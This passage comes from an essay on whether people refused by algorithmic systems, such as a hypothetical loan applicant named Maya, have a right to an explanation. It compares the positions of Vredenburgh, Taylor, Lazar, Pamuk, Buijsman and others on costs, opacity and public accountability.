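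How rare these cases are matters less than what else the bank could do with the money. Suppose that, after checking files and auditing results, a bank still has 100 wrong refusals among 10,000. Sending every refused applicant an explanation costs €5 each, or €50,000, and leads to 20 corrections. For the same money, the bank could pay staff to review 1,000 randomly chosen refusals at €50 each, which would find about 10 of the mistakes. The explanations are better value, even though they help only one refused applicant in 500. If a review cost €20, the bank could afford 2,500 of them and find about 25 mistakes, and Karlan and Kugelberg would have the better of the argument. (These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have collected real ones.)

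A defender of the right could also reject this way of counting. Vredenburgh asks whether a policy can be justified to each person, not whether it does the most good overall. If only an explanation would have revealed the mistake in someone's case, she has a serious complaint against a bank that sends none, while the bank's complaint about paying €5 is trivial. But before anyone knows who the 20 people are, each refused applicant has only a 1 in 500 chance of being one of them, and she might prefer a cheaper loan to an explanation. So how strong this objection is depends on whether we compare complaints before or after people know if they are among the 20.

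Taylor doubts that the explanations people want exist. One worry is that nobody may be able to identify what made the difference in a complex system. This seems overstated for a bank that can rerun its model, although the bank may struggle to find a short answer. The more serious worry is that a machine doesn't have reasons, and an applicant needs to know why the lender counted loan history to find out whether a mortgage rule is fair. Taylor compares asking a machine for its reasons to blaming a tree for dropping a branch on a car.

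The obvious reply is that the people who use the machine can be asked to justify what they chose to predict, which facts they included and where they put the cut-off. Taylor considers this but points out that companies usually hide their reasons too. A right to explanation, though, is meant to overcome that secrecy. The objection is harder to answer for rules that nobody chose. If a model learned by itself to penalise short loan histories, the only reason the lender can honestly give may be that such histories were associated with default in its records. The lender may not know whether it is rewarding responsibility or wealth.

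Taylor therefore recommends judging opaque systems by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich or makes it harder for people to move up in society, that justifies objecting to it, whatever the reasons behind it. Taylor compares this with Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than what the men responsible think of them. This approach works well for group-level unfairness, but Taylor acknowledges that it is unclear how well it would serve the other purposes of explanations, such as protecting people's control over their own lives.

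### What the bank would owe and what it would cost

Vredenburgh argues that people should learn the relevant rules in outline, the main reasons for them, and what generally causes the outcome the decision-maker cares about, but that they have no general claim to know how their own case was decided. Maya's bank would have to publish roughly how it scores people, explain why it counts years at an address, and tell her what tends to help people repay, but it would not have to tell her how she came to score 360.

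The general causal knowledge is the most unusual part. Maya can learn from a counterfactual explanation what would change the model's output, while Vredenburgh wants her to know what would make her more likely to repay and how the rules reward it. This discourages people from pursuing changes that only improve how their application looks, and the advice is more likely to still apply after the bank refits its model. But somebody has to research what makes people more likely to repay.

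Knowing the general rules also does little to help a person whose file contains a mistake. Vredenburgh argues that knowing the method is often sufficient and cites Robodebt, but many people affected by Robodebt also needed old payslips.

The case for keeping to general rules is that the alternatives have too many drawbacks. A detailed explanation may be accurate but too complicated for most people to use, and a simple one may leave out what matters. The bank could tailor an explanation to each person, but it would have to collect a lot of information about her life and document every decision in great detail. Vredenburgh proposes outline descriptions combined with free experts and advocates, much like Huang and Grote's case workers. An expert who sees many clients could also notice patterns that no client could spot alone, such as dozens of people with bipolar disorder reporting that they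 failed the same personality test.

Most of the benefit here seems to come from the experts. With an adviser, Maya could use a technical document she would never read by herself, and without one, even a good summary might not tell her whether to complain. Vredenburgh says the cost is tolerable because much of what an expert needs to know concerns the institution rather than each decision. This is plausible for a welfare agency with thousands of similar cases, but someone would still have to pay the advisers.

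Taylor objects that a right to explanation would subject banks, insurers and hospitals to far closer scrutiny than bank managers or actuaries ever faced. American lenders have had to give refusal notices for about 50 years, which suggests that a limited duty is manageable. This is weaker evidence that Vredenburgh's proposal would be manageable, because the notice doesn't require lenders to defend their rules.

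A right to an explanation could also make decisions worse. In the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, Cordasco and Véliz argue that an explanation helps people advocate for themselves only if it is reliable, meaning it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning others can check it. They hold that both requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where the decision-maker has to discover the right criteria and can't set them in advance. They find this conflict in human decisions and a similar one in AI systems.

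For example, a school hiring a head teacher could publish a checklist of qualifications and experience, so that rejected candidates could verify that it followed the list. But the hiring panel might realise during the interviews that the school most needs someone who can end a feud among its staff. The panel may then hire the wrong person if it sticks to the list, but departing from the list would make its explanation much harder for candidates to check.

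The argument looks strong for hiring and weaker for loans. A lender already knows that it wants repayment and only has to discover what predicts it. Readable models also seem to lose little accuracy on the data lenders mostly use. Cordasco and Véliz reject only a general right, based on self-advocacy, to "thick" explanations. They accept that organisations sometimes owe such explanations for the sake of legality, fairness or trust, so in practice they may disagree with Vredenburgh about fewer cases than it appears.

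Buijsman adds that a more accurate system doesn't always produce more accurate decisions, because people often decide with its help. In one experiment, participants judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55.5% of the time on their own. With advice from an AI system that was right 86% of the time, they were right only 53.9% of the time, mostly because they kept their own answers when the system disagreed. In another experiment, with 181 professional recruiters, those with a highly accurate system did worse overall than those with a less accurate one, apparently because they made less effort. These results weaken the case for giving up explanations for accuracy, but they don't show that explanations would improve decisions. Buijsman concedes that the usual explanation methods have brought little or no improvement, though a few studies had better results with explanations that made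 the system's answers easier to check.

### What decision-makers owe the public

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), Seth Lazar bases the case for explanations on the public's need to check how power is used, rather than on Maya's interests. AI systems give some people power over others and strengthen the power they already have. Lazar argues that power has to meet standards of legitimacy and proper authority. As Taylor describes the argument, whoever authorises the use of power must be able to find out whether it meets those standards. In a democracy, that is ultimately the public, and citizens can't check a system that nobody can explain to them.

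Under this duty, the public needs to know who authorised the system, whether the same rules apply to everybody and whether it can accept those rules, but not why Maya got 360 points. The objection about rare cases is also weaker here, because one explanation of the system serves everyone. Karlan and Kugelberg reject rights to system-level explanations too, as superfluous, unobtainable or second-best, but they can't do so just by pointing out how few refused applicants would benefit.

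In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk agrees that governments should answer to the public but thinks Lazar's standards are too easy to meet. England's 2020 exam grading model was properly authorised by the education secretary, followed rules and did not discriminate on any legally protected ground. The public still rejected it because it favoured private schools. Pamuk wants officials to give a "system-level justification" that covers why they set up the system, what they built it to optimise, how well it does this and who gains or loses. Citizens would then judge it by political standards they are free to argue about.

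On this view, individual explanations from a government can even do harm. In March 2025 the US State Department announced that it would use an AI tool to find foreign students whose social media posts showed support for Hamas or other designated terrorist groups, and revoke their visas. If the department explained a decision by listing the phrases a student should have left out, other students could protect themselves by censoring what they write. Pamuk would rather ask how the department defined support for terrorism, whose posts it used as examples, and how it weighs wrongly revoking a visa against missing a sympathiser.

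Publishing technical details doesn't replace such answers. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has been unusually open about a tool that scores the risk of child maltreatment, releasing much of its data and commissioning outside evaluations. But researchers still disagree about whether the tool is biased, and Pamuk notes that officials have never defended their choices in a public forum accessible to the families most affected.

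Pamuk attributes the protests to the government's account of the exam model, but the grades alone might have triggered them. A system-level justification helps people mainly when many of them have the same complaint. It would not help an applicant whose debt ratio someone mistyped. Pamuk is also writing about governments, which act in the public's name, unlike private banks. The public could still demand a similar account from a bank through its regulator.

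### A score that nobody can put into reasons

The positions differ most clearly over a score that is accurate and legal but makes no sense to anyone. Suppose Maya's bank replaces its scorecard with a model that uses thousands of details from people's bank transactions. Of every 1,000 applicants, the number refused who would have repaid falls from 170 to 120. Immigrants repay as often as others with the same score. Lenders in Maya's country don't have to give reasons. The bank refuses her based on the model's score, then reruns the model and finds that she would have got the loan if she had paid her phone bill six days earlier and bought petrol less often. Nobody knows why these things should matter.

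Taylor's approach would probably allow the model, because the bank wrongly refuses 50 fewer people and treats both groups alike. Karlan and Kugelberg would presumably say that Maya can't have a right to reasons that nobody can give. But the bank made those reasons impossible to give when it chose this model. A landlord who puts up a building with no room for a fire escape can't use the lack of room to argue that the tenants have no right to one. Cordasco and Véliz would say that Maya's interest in self-advocacy doesn't settle whether she has a right to an explanation, and would ask whether fairness or trust requires something more.

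Babic and colleagues would want a justification, and the bank's lower error rate is a fairly good one. They compare such systems to paracetamol, which people trust because institutions test and regulate it, although scientists don't fully understand how it works. The comparison is too favorable to the bank. People take paracetamol for their own benefit and can stop if it doesn't help, whereas Maya never chose the model and the bank profits from it.

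When institutions distribute harms or entitlements and the stakes are high, Vredenburgh's right to an explanation forbids opaque procedures that give people no chance to understand how to meet the rules. On this account, US credit law treats credit as an entitlement. If that is correct, the bank has to go back to its scorecard, which would wrongly refuse 50 more people in every 1,000. Explanations would make up for this only if at least 50 of the 170 used them to get their refusals reversed, which is a lot to expect. If fewer do, the extra people wrongly refused have a serious complaint against the right itself.

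If credit is only a benefit, Vredenburgh requires that people be equally well placed to meet the criteria. The new model meets a literal reading of this standard, because everyone is equally uninformed. Vredenburgh can't intend this, so the standard should probably also require some minimum level of understanding.

For Lazar, the model would be acceptable only if the public could establish that the bank was using its power legitimately. The kind of system-level justification Pamuk describes might make this possible, because the bank can defend its aims, error rates and effects on different groups without explaining any individual score. Maya would then know why her country tolerates the model, but she still wouldn't know why she was refused.

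Sarid and Ben-Zvi would still see a loss. In *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, they argue that giving people adequate reasons is an important part of respecting their agency, and that public agencies compromise this when they rely on predictions nobody can explain. The bank could show Maya some respect by telling her honestly that it can't give her meaningful reasons, and that it uses the model because the model wrongly refuses fewer people. It could also tell her how often the model is still wrong and whom she can ask to look at her case. She would have no cause to feel deceived if she found out how the bank wrote this letter, whereas she might if the letter gave carefully selected reasons. But she couldn't use the honest letter to plan.

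Buijsman would keep the model but use it only for approvals, as in the example of a health insurer whose AI system automatically pays claims that score above a threshold and passes the rest to an employee, who decides without its help. Maya's bank could do the same. Suppose the model approves 700 of every 1,000 applicants, and loan officers decide about the other 300, including 120 who would repay. If the officers lend to 50 of the 300 and 40 of those repay, wrong refusals fall from 120 to 80, less than half the number under the scorecard. Everyone the bank still refuses can hear the reasons from the officer who decided.

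No applicant is worse off than with the model alone, because the officers see only people the model would have refused. But the bank is worse off if one default costs as much as nine repaid loans earn. The 10 defaults then cost it the profit on 90 loans, while the 40 good borrowers bring in the profit on 40, and it also has to pay the officers. So it would have little reason to work this way unless the law required it. The officers would also need to judge each file afresh. If they know the model has already turned these people down, they may refuse nearly all of them and think of the reasons afterwards.
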